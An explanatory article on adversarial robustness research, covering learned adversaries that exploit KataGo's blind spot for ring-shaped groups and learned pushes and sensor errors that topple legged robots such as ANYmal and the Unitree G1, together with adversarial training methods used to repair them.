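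This adversary uses the bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. The joint is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays in one half of the gap, the owner can play in the other. *Iterated adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, describes a game in which KataGo forms its first joint on move 24 and has a large ring by move 102. Once the adversary has surrounded such a ring, it threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo makes the usual reply by connecting, but this uses up a liberty that the ring needed, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have escaped by capturing any of several adversary stones that had only one liberty.

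The second adversary started from the original ring-building one and passes for its first few moves. It won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits and 5 percent when KataGo used 4,096. Both adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but they were not winning simply by searching more, since each still won more than half its games with only 64 visits.

The table lists the main re-attacks. The last column compares the total computation used to train each adversary, including the adversary it started from, with the computation used to train its victim.

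| Victim | Adversary | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 | At 65,536 | Share of victim's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 network | Ring at the side | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| December 2023 network | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023 network | Narrow ring attack | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | Large ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
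| After nine rounds | Bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Opening passes | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

The low figures at 4,096 visits in the last two rows are the best evidence that a repair made KataGo safer. But an adversary's progress is hard to predict. The original adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep searches. The bamboo-joint adversary had stalled when the researchers stopped training it at 1,401 GPU-days. Nobody knows whether it would have had a similar breakthrough, but the ninth adversary's results show that weaknesses remained.

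### Whether the repairs add up

Between December 2023 and May 2024, KataGo learned to defeat the narrow attack almost completely, but after another 293 GPU-days of training, the adversary beat it with a larger ring. This could mean that KataGo learns to handle only the versions of the trap in its training data. It could also mean that each repair increases the compute needed for the next attack, so that enough repairs would eventually make an attack impractical.

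Wu thinks the repairs keep failing because there are too many kinds of ring fights to cover. The ring can be long or short, with a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided, and every group involved can have a different number of liberties. If ten such features had three possible values each, there would be 59,049 combinations. Ordinary fights between groups vary just as much, but they come up constantly in self-play, so the network gets enough practice. Once an adversary has found one weak spot, it has little incentive to find others, so we can infer little from its attack about how many remain.

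In an interview published around March 2026, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gave an example of a rule that fails for groups that form a ring. Players often judge whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is usually false and will not keep the group alive. But a ring-shaped group can live with two eyes that look false by this test. People are often puzzled the first time they see this, but most understand the exception once someone explains it, whereas a network seems to need examples in many configurations.

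The repairs carry over to some attacks that KataGo was not trained against. During the first four rounds of iterated training, KataGo became steadily more resistant to the narrow attack, which Tseng and colleagues had developed against a different network and never used in those rounds. The final network lost only 5 percent of its games against that adversary. Wu also told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. So the strict version of the first view, in which the network memorizes one pattern at a time, is too pessimistic. But KataGo still misjudges a few kinds of ring, and an adversary can search for them.

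The evidence that attacks are coming to require more compute is mixed. Successfully re-attacking KataGo's official networks took about 1,155 GPU-days of additional training in the first case, 1,098 in the second and 293 in the third. These figures show no upward trend, but they are not strictly comparable because the adversaries started from different points and reached different win rates.

The compute needed to train an adversary rose during the nine rounds. The first adversary took about 238 GPU-days to work up to a victim using 1,024 visits. The fifth, sixth and eighth never got beyond 32 visits within their compute budgets, and the ninth took 1,005 GPU-days to reach 512. Part of the difference is due to the stricter standard the researchers set for the ninth adversary before increasing KataGo's search. They also doubt that the victims in rounds five, six and eight were unusually robust,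 because the ninth adversary beat those too.

Search has also become a better defense. The undefended KataGo still lost 72 percent of games at ten million visits. None of the defended networks lost that often at 65,536 visits, which take a small fraction of the time per move. But the defended networks need much more search against these adversaries than against normal opponents. In tests by Tseng and colleagues, each network needed more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat a copy of itself using 512 visits, even though 512 visits make most of these networks far stronger than any human.

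On balance, the repairs have made KataGo harder to beat, especially when it searches deeply. But in every re-attack on a repaired network, training the adversary took at most about a quarter of the computation that had gone into training that network.

Within the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days in total, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train KataGo to resist them. Although the repairs took less compute, a defender who wants to fix a weakness before anyone exploits it has to find the attack first and so needs the compute for both, while an attacker needs only one version of the trap that the defender has missed.

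Tseng and colleagues suggest that defenders could benefit from ways to find attacks with less computation. If finding an attack had taken no more computation than repairing it, the same total would have allowed about 86 rounds instead of nine. Whether that would be enough depends on how many kinds of ring fight each round covers. They also propose looking for training methods that let a network generalize from a few examples, as people do. Another option is to keep updating the victim while the attacker trains against it, so that the attacker no longer has the advantage of a fixed opponent.

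Changes to the network might reduce the number of examples needed. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, tested a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers on 24 recorded games by the original adversary. The hybrid lowered their measure of how often an attack would succeed from 70 to 24 percent. The official KataGo networks did even better against that adversary but later lost to new adversaries, so the hybrid would also need to be tested against new adversaries trained to beat it.

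### Networks released since the last test

The newest official KataGo network with published results against a freshly trained adversary appears to be from May 2024. KataGo's developers also began releasing larger and stronger networks that month. Tseng and colleagues did not test these because their modified version of KataGo could not run them without further engineering work.

KataGo has changed considerably since then. Its official transformer networks came out in mid-2026, and AI Sensei moved its analysis service to the strongest of them within about a week. Researchers also use recent KataGo networks as a standard of correct play. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image-generating model to mark good moves on pictures of Go boards, and counted a move as correct if it matched the choice of a newer KataGo network at 400 visits. The positions came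 from games between strong amateurs, where large rings are rare, so any error KataGo makes in judging them would hardly affect the results.

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu said that the problem was still unsolved as a research question and that KataGo would continue to fail in some specific configurations. The interview is undated but took place before the transformer networks came out. Those networks may have benefited from several more years of ring positions in KataGo's training data, but the only transformer known to have been attacked this way, which Tseng and colleagues trained themselves, lost most of its games.

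## Learned pushes and sensor errors that make a walking robot fall

An attacker can freeze a walking robot's policy and train an adversary against it, as with KataGo. A walking robot usually has no opponent, so the adversary chooses disturbances instead of moves. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot.

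The first controller is a small network that receives only measurements of the robot's own body. Shi and colleagues trained this "blind controller" from published code as a simple test case. Takahiro Miki and colleagues developed the second, which also uses scans of the ground's height and a memory of recent observations. The winning team used it in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition, and it rarely fails in the field.

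### Rewarding the adversary for a fall

At every control step, the adversary receives the same observations as the walking policy and chooses a disturbance. Shi and colleagues trained it with PPO to maximize

E[ Σₜ γᵗ (−1 + r_aux) ] − λ · Πᵢ ‖θᵢ‖∞.

The −1 is a penalty for every step on which the robot has not yet failed, so the adversary does best by causing a fall early. The last term keeps the attack smooth. The auxiliary reward is

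r_aux = c₁ g_z + c₂ (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ| / τ_lim,ⱼ − 1).

g_z measures how far the body has tipped over and is −1 when the robot is standing. The second term rewards fast rolling and pitching, and the third rewards torques τⱼ above each joint's limit. These terms give the adversary a learning signal before it causes its first fall, which the chess exploiter did not have. Training converged in 240 iterations with all the terms, 650 without the tipping and shaking terms, and 720 without the torque term. The robot still fell in the last two cases.

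Shi and colleagues tried the more obvious choice of giving the adversary the negative of the robot's own reward, but the adversary never learned to make the robot fall. The robot's reward mostly measures how well it walks, for example how closely it follows its commanded speed and how little torque it uses. A fall ends the run, so both the robot and the adversary get zero reward from then on.

Suppose a disturbed robot earns −0.5 points per step while it stays on its feet. The adversary then earns 0.5 points per step, or 500 over 1,000 steps, but only 25 if it knocks the robot over at step 50. It therefore learns to keep the robot upright and walking badly, as Shi and colleagues observed. The attack also failed when they kept the auxiliary terms but removed the constant penalty, probably because the adversary stopped earning points for shaking the robot once the robot fell.

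In the humanoid games, the adversary's goal was exactly to make the victim lose, so this problem did not arise, but it matters for later attacks on walking robots. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the negated reward on a simulated ANYmal to avoid designing a reward by hand. A large drop in the robot's score under such an attack may mean only that the robot walks badly without falling.

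### Keeping the attack realistic

Shi and colleagues limited their adversary to disturbances that a robot might meet in use, because an adversary with unlimited force could knock over any robot. These were pushes, errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and bad velocity commands from a user or navigation system. They did not add errors to the joint sensor readings because modern joint sensors are almost exact. Orientation estimates are much less accurate. Their peak errors were almost 3 degrees when Shi and colleagues compared them with motion-capture measurements on a flat indoor floor.

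When only the size of the disturbance was limited, the adversary learned to jump back and forth between the largest positive and negative errors, which real sensors seldom do. The last term of its objective discourages this by penalizing large network weights. In that term, θᵢ is the weights of layer i, and the product of the layers' norms is an upper bound on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. With this penalty, the attacks varied smoothly and still made the robot fall.

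Against the Miki controller, Shi and colleagues also let each perturbation change by at most a tenth of its maximum value per 0.02-second step. With errors of up to 3 degrees in either direction, the adversary therefore needs at least 0.4 seconds to go from one extreme to the other.

### Four push tests and a hundred volunteers

Engineers have traditionally tested the balance of legged robots by pushing them by hand, kicking them, dragging them with ropes, poking them with sticks and swinging balls at them. Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, proposed a pneumatic ram as a repeatable replacement and tried it on Digit, a humanoid. Repeatable pushes are easier to arrange in simulation, where Shi and colleagues put the blind controller through four standard tests as it walked at 0.4 meters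 per second on flat ground:

- a constant push of random strength and direction
- a new random push every two seconds
- a new push every two seconds, always at full strength but in a random direction
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

The pushes could reach 100 N along each horizontal axis. None of the tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. With the same force limits, the learned adversary made the robot fall every time.

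The 1,000 trials without a fall put a limit on how often random pushes are likely to make the robot fall. If each trial independently causes a fall with probability p, the chance of seeing no falls is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5 percent when p exceeds about 0.3 percent, so a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower than that. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a robot that went through one such trial per minute would still fall about every five and a half hours.

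However, the random trials don't bound the worst case, because a sequence that makes the robot fall can be too rare to appear in them, like the precisely timed 60 N pushes in the toy model.

Besides its training, the adversary had the advantage of being able to change its force at every control step in response to the robot's movements, while three of the standard tests held a force for two seconds or longer. A comparison with human attackers made the adversary's task harder in this respect.

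Shi and colleagues recruited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the blind controller in simulation. The volunteers could use joysticks to push the robot with up to 100 N along each axis and to override its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and only three made the robot fall.

For this comparison, Shi and colleagues trained an adversary that could not observe the robot's joints and could change its output only five times per second. It made the robot fall after 1.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds for the three successful volunteers. The falls it caused were also more violent. An attack can therefore succeed without fast changes of force.

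The volunteers had only five minutes, while the adversary had a whole training run, so the result is weak evidence of what a patient expert could achieve. But the controller should have been easy to knock over, since it had never been trained against random pushes. A developer who relied on a few minutes of testing by one of these volunteers would have passed the controller 97 times out of 100.

### Three degrees of orientation error

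Shi and colleagues trained an adversary against the Miki controller. It could falsify the orientation estimate by up to 3 degrees and choose velocity commands of up to 0.5 meters per second and 0.5 radians per second. In simulation, the adversary made the robot fall on flat ground. The same attack toppled a real ANYmal, although the team protected the hardware by stopping a recorded run just before the robot hit the ground. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, the robot kept its balance in simulation and in reality.

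This agreement is good evidence that the weakness is in the controller, not the simulator. The fall shows that some errors within 3 degrees can topple the robot when combined with the wrong commands. The survival at 2 degrees is less informative, because it shows only that a scaled-down version of one attack failed. An adversary trained for the lower limit might succeed.

Errors of almost 3 degrees occurred during ordinary walking indoors, and errors tend to be larger on slippery or uneven ground. The robot normally copes because the errors do not coincide with the wrong commands at the wrong moments. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible", but they do not estimate how often a combination that makes the robot fall would occur by chance. The controller's record in the field suggests that such combinations are rare.

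In simulation, Shi and colleagues also let adversaries apply forces of up to 15 N to the robot's feet, to imitate stumbling and slipping. They then trained adversaries to use commands, orientation errors and forces, alone and in every combination. No single type of disturbance made the robot fall, but every pair did, and so did all three together. They did not test the forces on the real robot because they could not reproduce them accurately.

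Shi and colleagues conclude that combined attacks are better at finding a controller's worst cases. This may be partly because a combined attack disturbs the robot more, since each type of attack kept its full limit when they added another. They would have to lower the limits as they add types to tell whether combining attacks helps beyond the extra disturbance. A single type can also be enough, as in *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, where false readings from the inertial sensor alone made an undefended humanoid fall.

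The adversary can also use the terrain. On simulated stairs, it turned the robot toward an edge and then made it fall there, while on flat ground it attacked without turning the robot first. Shi and colleagues produced other failures by changing the weights in the adversary's reward. In one, the robot's body hit its own front leg, and in another, a knee motor exceeded its torque limit.

These attacks also work on controllers that aren't neural networks. Shi and colleagues attacked a model predictive controller for another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. This type of controller uses an explicit physical model to plan the next moments of movement, and it replans continually. The adversary made the simulated A1 fall under the same limits on commands and orientation errors as for the Miki controller. So some of the vulnerability probably comes from relying on wrong orientation estimates, which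 affects any controller that needs them to balance. Shi and colleagues do not report the smallest error that makes this controller fall, so the experiment does not show whether it is more or less robust than a learned one.

### Repairs on one side and on both

Shi and colleagues repaired both controllers by training them further, with learned attacks replacing some of the random disturbances. For the blind controller, they deliberately started with an adversary that could push the robot toward only one side. After this training, a new adversary that could push either way made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing it toward the other side.

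In a longer experiment, the robot's controller had practiced only against random pushes within 45 degrees of straight forward or backward. The first adversary made the robot fall by pushing it to the left, a direction outside that range. After further training, the robot resisted leftward pushes better but was vulnerable to rightward ones, which a second adversary exploited. After another round, it resisted pushes to both sides better than before. Shi and colleagues confirmed each step by measuring the smallest constant push that made the robot fall in each direction.

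A robot with a symmetrical body could respond to a push from the right with the mirror image of its response to a push from the left. The experiment shows that this network did not learn to do so by itself. In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) penalize a humanoid's policy during training if its responses to mirrored situations are not mirror images of each other. The penalty is meant to produce a more natural gait, but it might also help a repair for pushes from one side carry over to pushes from the other.

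The Miki controller's repair went better. During further training, each simulated robot had a 5 percent chance of facing the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. The adversary used all three types of disturbance. Shi and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired controller, but the new adversary failed. Another attack, with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, also failed, even on the real robot while an operator applied additional disturbances.

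The repaired robot also kept its balance better on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost it. The repair had little effect on normal walking. On four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by no more than 0.008 meters per second.

KataGo, by contrast, lost to a new adversary after every repair that researchers tested in this way. The difference may be because the robot's adversary had far fewer options. In the attack on commands and orientation, it chose only six numbers per step, all within narrow limits, while a Go adversary can choose among hundreds of moves and plan a trap over a whole game. A few learned attacks may therefore cover most of the failures that the robot's adversary can cause.

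The attacks may also have failed only because the adversary settled on a poor strategy. Shi and colleagues report that each training run tends to converge on one strategy and that their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness. During KataGo's nine rounds of repair, three adversaries made little progress against victims that a later adversary beat. The re-attacks on the Miki controller also left out its 208 measurements of ground height, which Shi and colleagues expect to be vulnerable too.

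### Limits of random training disturbances

Domain randomization means training in simulation with randomly varied physics, noise and pushes, so the policy can cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. *HIGenNTO* (2026) gives typical settings for the Unitree G1 humanoid. Each simulated robot gets its own friction and center of mass, along with a small constant error in its joint readings. Every one to three seconds, a random push changes its velocity by up to 0.5 meters per second.

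To test how much training with random forces helps, Shi and colleagues trained one controller without them and another with forces of up to 100 N that changed five times per second. They then trained an adversary against each controller, varying the maximum force during training and giving the adversary the current limit as an input. Finally, they lowered the limit until the robot could withstand its adversary.

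On flat ground, rough ground, stairs and boxes, the controller trained with random forces withstood a wider range of learned pushes than the one trained without random forces. A third controller, trained further against learned attacks, did best, especially on uneven ground. Domain randomization made the robot more robust, but the robot still fell to learned forces no larger than those it had practiced against. Each controller faced a different adversary, so some of the difference between the controllers could be due to how well each adversary had learned.

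A rough calculation shows why training with random forces leaves a policy vulnerable to some attacks. At five forces per second, an attack lasting 1.4 seconds consists of seven forces. If each force has to point into the right quarter of all directions, a random sequence will match about once in 4⁷, or 16,384, attempts. Such sequences will occur occasionally during training, but they barely affect the average reward. If the force can change every 0.02 seconds, the sequence has 70 forces, and the chance of a match falls to about 1 in 10⁴².

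The type of sensor noise matters as well as the amount. Engineers often add a fresh random error, averaging zero, to each sensor reading. A policy can learn to rely on such readings because the errors cancel out over time. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), which describes training a humanoid to dance, points out that real position estimates also drift and can stay wrong in one direction. A policy trained with the usual noise followed its faulty position estimate, drifted sideways and sometimes fell. A version trained with drifting errors learned to rely less on the estimate, and it scored lower in simulation (35.4 points compared with 40.3) but did better on the real robot.

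In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) at ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, report that rare failures can persist in policies that perform well on average. They keep the random disturbances but change how often the robot practices each one. During training, a second network predicts dangerous tilts, unwanted contacts and legs folding too close to the body, and the robot practices more in situations where the worst predicted outcomes are bad. In simulation on terrain weighted toward the harder levels, the failure rate was 4.8 percent, compared with 6.2 percent for a method that favors tasks on which the robot is improving. On real robots, the new method reduced lower-leg collisions by 63 percent.

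This method takes less compute than training an adversary, and it reduces failures that random sampling already produces. But it can only repeat disturbances that have come up at random, so it would rarely help against a sequence with a 1 in 10⁴² chance of coming up.

### Searches on newer robots

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison between random and learned disturbances on a simulated Unitree G1. Their adversary could alter the robot's sensor readings, terrain map, actions and motor strength. The random disturbances affected the same quantities within the same limits. A policy trained with domain randomization completed 94.4 percent of its runs under random disturbances and none under the learned attack.

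They also made the adversary pay a fixed cost for every step on which it interfered. If bₜ is 1 when it attacks at step t and 0 otherwise, the adversary maximizes

E[ Σₜ Rₜ ] − λ Σₜ bₜ,

where Rₜ rewards falls and unstable movement. A higher λ leads to fewer attacks. In one example, the adversary left the robot alone on flat ground and intervened only as it was about to climb stairs, where a few brief disturbances made it fall. The robot's vulnerability thus changes from moment to moment, and a test that spreads its disturbances evenly wastes most of them on moments when the robot is stable.

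In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) searched for difficult ground instead. Each terrain combines eight bumps or hollows, described by 64 numbers. The search keeps the hardest terrain it finds for each mixture of errors, such as stumbling, turning the wrong way or hitting the ground too hard, so the results cover a range of weaknesses. It found 930 terrains for Cassie, a two-legged robot, and 1,129 for ANYmal. In one case, Cassie veered to one side while crossing a narrow platform, but only if the platform had a particular width.

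The table compares ordinary tests with searches in simulation. For the terrain tests, success means the robot's body did not hit anything. The controllers in those tests had trained only on hand-made terrain.

| Robot | Ordinary test | Success | Search | Success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, blind controller | Standard pushes | 100% | Learned pushes | 0% | Shi and colleagues |
| Unitree G1 | Random disturbances | 94.4% | Learned disturbances | 0% | Zhang and colleagues |
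| Cassie | Hand-made terrain | 99.7% | Searched terrain | 74.3% | Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues |
| ANYmal | Hand-made terrain | 97.1% | Searched terrain | 59.8% | Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues |

The terrain search lowers success less than the learned attacks do, partly because the terrain is fixed before the robot starts walking, whereas a learned adversary reacts to each step. The search also targeted an earlier version of each controller. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues warn that some of their terrains may be impossible to cross. But after ANYmal had trained on half of the terrains the search had found for it, it avoided body collisions in 91.4 percent of runs on searched terrains it had not seen. A better controller could therefore have avoided most of the original failures. Nobody ran a new search against the improved controller, so this figure does not show how many weaknesses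 remained.

Where an attack acts can matter as much as its size. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked the sensor readings of a simulated four-wheeled robot. The robot still reached its goal when they spread the errors evenly over all the readings, but it ran into hazards and never arrived when they concentrated the same total error on readings from the front.

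Two 2026 studies of four-legged robots used the same force limit, 50 N, and got very different results. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures in 200 trials with 50 N pushes, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5 percent for such pushes. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an adversary could apply up to 50 N anywhere on the torso of a simulated Unitree Go2, in any direction, and the robot's ordinary walking controller stayed safe in only 16 percent of trials. Surviving 200 pushes of 50 N evidently does not show that forces of that size are harmless, but the gap between the studies does not measure how much worse learned forces are, because the robots and controllers also differ.

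The second study also tested a safety filter, which changes a command if it predicts that the worst disturbance could then make the robot fail. With this filter, the Go2 stayed safe in all 50 trials. With so few trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 6 percent, even against this particular adversary.

### What published tests still measure

Many recent studies of legged robots still use fixed or random disturbances. *HWC-Loco* (2025) applies random forces of up to 200 N to the parts of a simulated humanoid, either once per second or for half a second at a time. *ADP* (2026) pushes a humanoid in four directions, increasing the push in steps to find the strongest one it can withstand 80 percent of the time. This threshold is useful for comparing controllers, but it allows one fall in five and covers only four directions.

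Random tests can expose a fragile controller if the disturbances are strong enough. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), the strongest random changes to a two-legged robot's commands reduced the success rate of a policy trained without an adversary to 12 percent. Random tests are less informative about a controller that passes. *Taming the Adversary* (2026), which tests simulated pendulums with a range of constant forces, states that this "is not a worst-case evaluation".

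Formal standards are at an early stage. ASTM International has proposed a test of how well legged robots withstand disturbances. Robotics 24/7's *ASTM International Proposes Test Method for Legged Robots* describes the proposal as a starting point for agreement among researchers, manufacturers and regulators. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft in June 2026. The Robot Report describes a framework for humanoid standards whose list of things still to be created includes stability measures and methods for testing stability. If the eventual tests consist only of fixed and random pushes, a robot with the blind controller's weakness could pass them.

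## Training robots against learned disturbances

Shi and colleagues started from a finished controller and used learned attacks to fix its weaknesses. Engineers can also train a controller and its adversary together, so the disturbances get harder to withstand as the controller improves. Most work of this kind builds on a method Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

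### Two learners and one reward

Pinto and colleagues wanted policies trained in a simulator to still work on a real robot. Simulators get quantities like friction and mass slightly wrong, and such an error affects a robot much as an extra force would. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force on the robot's foot against the direction of motion. They reasoned that a policy able to withstand every force up to some limit should also withstand the simulator's errors.

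Write π for the controller's policy, δ for the adversary's, dₜ for the force the adversary applies at step t, and F for the largest force it may use. Training looks for

max_π min_δ E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ, dₜ) ], with ‖dₜ‖ ≤ F.

The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's. If F is zero, the training is ordinary reinforcement learning, and a larger F makes it more pessimistic.

In theory, the two players have an equilibrium, but computing it exactly is infeasible for robot tasks. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained the controller for a number of iterations against a frozen adversary, then trained the adversary against the frozen controller, and repeated the cycle. This method is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) explains that with neural networks, the objective does not have a simple shape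 with a single best point.

They tried the method on five simulated tasks, including a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. In the cart task, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay underneath. Pushing the other way would have been less effective because the cart could have slowed down.

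Pinto and colleagues then froze the finished controllers and trained new adversaries against them. Controllers that had trained with an adversary withstood the new ones better than ordinary controllers did, and they also coped better with changes in mass and friction. They lost little or nothing in undisturbed runs. The best adversarially trained walker scored 5,854 points, compared with 5,418 for the best ordinary one, and the best hopper scored 3,590, compared with 3,614. The experiments used no real robots, so they did not test the original hope that the policies would transfer to hardware.

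### Why the adversary needs limits

If F is large enough, the adversary can prevent the robot from doing its task no matter what the controller does. Every action then leads to the same bad result, so the controller has nothing to learn from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening to a simulated two-legged runner, which spent much of its training with an unrestricted adversary close to the ground and barely moving.

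Training against a strong adversary can also make a robot overly cautious. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a narrow bridge, loses 10 for falling off, and gets nothing for staying where it is. If the adversary can always push it off, crossing is worth −10 in the worst case, so the max-min policy stays put, even if such a push would occur only once in a million real crossings. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) shows the same behavior in a small grid world, where planning for the worst case led the agent to avoid the path to its goal.

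Wu, Zhang and colleagues changed the adversary's reward to −(r + R(s)), where R(s) grows as the robot gets into danger, for example when its torso sinks below a certain height. The adversary loses reward for keeping the robot in danger, so it learns to weaken its attacks in those states. In simulation, the runner scored higher and more consistently than with an adversary that ignored danger. Making the attacks stronger in dangerous states had the opposite effect and badly destabilized training.

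The viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure, helps explain this. A robot near the kernel's edge can learn from a push it barely survives, but once it is outside, it learns nothing from further pushes.

### Limiting the cost per unit of force

Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, took their limit from H-infinity control, a classical way of designing controllers that bounds the largest possible ratio between a system's error and the disturbance causing it. For a four-legged robot, they defined the cost C as the gap between the highest possible task reward and the reward the robot actually gets. It grows when the robot misses its commanded speed, tilts, or carries its body at the wrong height. The constraint is

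Σₜ E[ C(sₜ) − η‖dₜ‖² ] < 0.

The number η is the cost allowed per unit of squared force, so a push of 100 N is allowed four times as much cost as a push of 50 N. The adversary, which Long and colleagues call the disturber, is trained to maximize the same quantity, C − η‖d‖². It therefore gains from a larger force only if the added cost is greater than the added allowance. Constant maximum force is no longer the obvious strategy, and the disturber has to find moments and directions in which a modest push does a lot of harm. Long and colleagues also capped its force at 100 N.

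Enforcing the constraint at every step would be too strict, because a robot needs time to recover after a push has ended. They therefore required only that

E[ η‖dₜ‖² − C(sₜ) + V(sₜ) − V(sₜ₊₁) ] > 0,

where V is the predicted future cost. A robot that is getting its balance back has a falling V, which counts in its favor.

Each round of training works as follows:

1. In simulation, 4,096 robots walk for 100 steps while the disturber pushes them.
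2. PPO updates the controller to increase its reward plus λ times the left side of the relaxed constraint.
3. A similar update trains the disturber to increase C − η‖d‖².
4. The weight λ rises if the controller violated the constraint and falls if it satisfied it.
5. η moves a tenth of the way toward the ratio of cost to squared force in the latest data.

Because of the last step, η follows what the robot currently achieves and is not a safety requirement set in advance. Long and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the relaxed constraint in every state it visits also meets the original one, since the V terms cancel from each step to the next. The proof bounds only the average over a long run with a given disturber, so it doesn't rule out an occasional fall or cover a new disturber.

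The experiments compared the full method with three variants: one without the constraint, one that kept the constraint but replaced the disturber with random pushes, and a baseline with random pushes only. The random pushes grew gradually to 100 N during training. The simulated tests covered slopes, stairs and uneven ground, with 32 runs each.

Under continuous random forces, the full method did about as well as the baseline on slopes and better on the other two terrains. The variant without the constraint failed immediately on all three, because training against an unrestricted disturber had left it unable to handle even random forces. When the robots received a sudden 150 N push every four seconds, those trained with the full method followed their commands more closely, especially on stairs and uneven ground.

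Long and colleagues then froze all four policies and trained a new disturber from scratch against each. The full method's policy withstood the attack many times, while the other three failed the first time. This is good evidence that the robustness extends beyond the disturber used in training. However, the paper shows the results as speed curves and gives no fall rates. The new disturbers also trained for only 500 rounds, a tenth as many as the policies, and were still penalized for the force they used.

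The method also reduced falls when a simulated robot walking on its hind legs was pushed with a force of 100 to 150 N, at least twice the limit used in training. On hardware, a Unitree Aliengo climbed stairs and withstood kicks and pulls on its legs, and a Unitree A1 stayed up on its hind legs when heavy objects hit it. These hardware demonstrations included no success rates or comparisons with other controllers.

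### Attacking a humanoid at selected moments

The study of the Unitree G1 humanoid, in which the attacker receives a penalty λ for each step on which it interferes, includes more measurements on a real robot. In *Keep on Going*, the version of the study published at AAAI in 2026, Zhang, Cao and colleagues compare training without disturbances, with random disturbances, with attacks at every step, and with the selective attacks that this penalty encourages.

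Training alternates between the robot's policy and the attacker's, starting from a robot that can already walk. The attacker maximizes its own expected reward for causing falls minus the robot's expected reward, an objective adapted from Guo and colleagues' work on two-player games. Zhang and colleagues avoided giving the attacker a reward that is simply the negative of the robot's, because an attacker trained that way may stop improving, which leaves the robot overfitted to a weak opponent.

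Training with attacks at every step left the robot worse at walking undisturbed than training with random disturbances did. In the earlier version of the study, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy can easily detect constant interference and respond by moving cautiously all the time, instead of correcting its particular weaknesses. With selective attacks, the penalty for attacking, λ, has to be in the right range. For whole-body movements, performance improved as λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then fell as λ rose to 10, leaving too few attacks to learn from.

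In simulation, policies trained on selective attacks completed 97.4 percent of runs under random disturbances and 95.7 percent under selective attacks. Policies trained on random disturbances failed every run under selective attacks. The walker trained on selective attacks also followed speed commands better when nothing disturbed it, with an average error of 0.19 meters per second instead of 0.25.

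On the real robot, Zhang and colleagues compared only these two kinds of training. The table gives the percentage of successful crossings.

| Terrain | Random disturbances in training | Selective attacks in training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54 | 90 |
| Stairs | 47 | 84 |
| Gravel | 71 | 93 |
| Sand | 73 | 90 |
| Grass | 82 | 95 |
| Average | 65 | 90 |

The paper reports a relative improvement of 40 percent, which corresponds to a rise of 25 percentage points in the average success rate. It says each rate comes from five groups of ten trials, but 50 trials can give only even percentages and some of the reported rates are not even numbers, so some detail must be imprecise. The differences on slopes and stairs are still far too large to be due to chance.

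The robot also had to perform a two-minute dance. With the controller trained on random disturbances, it lost its balance after 65 seconds. With the selectively trained controller, it finished the dance and followed the planned joint positions with 32 percent lower error.

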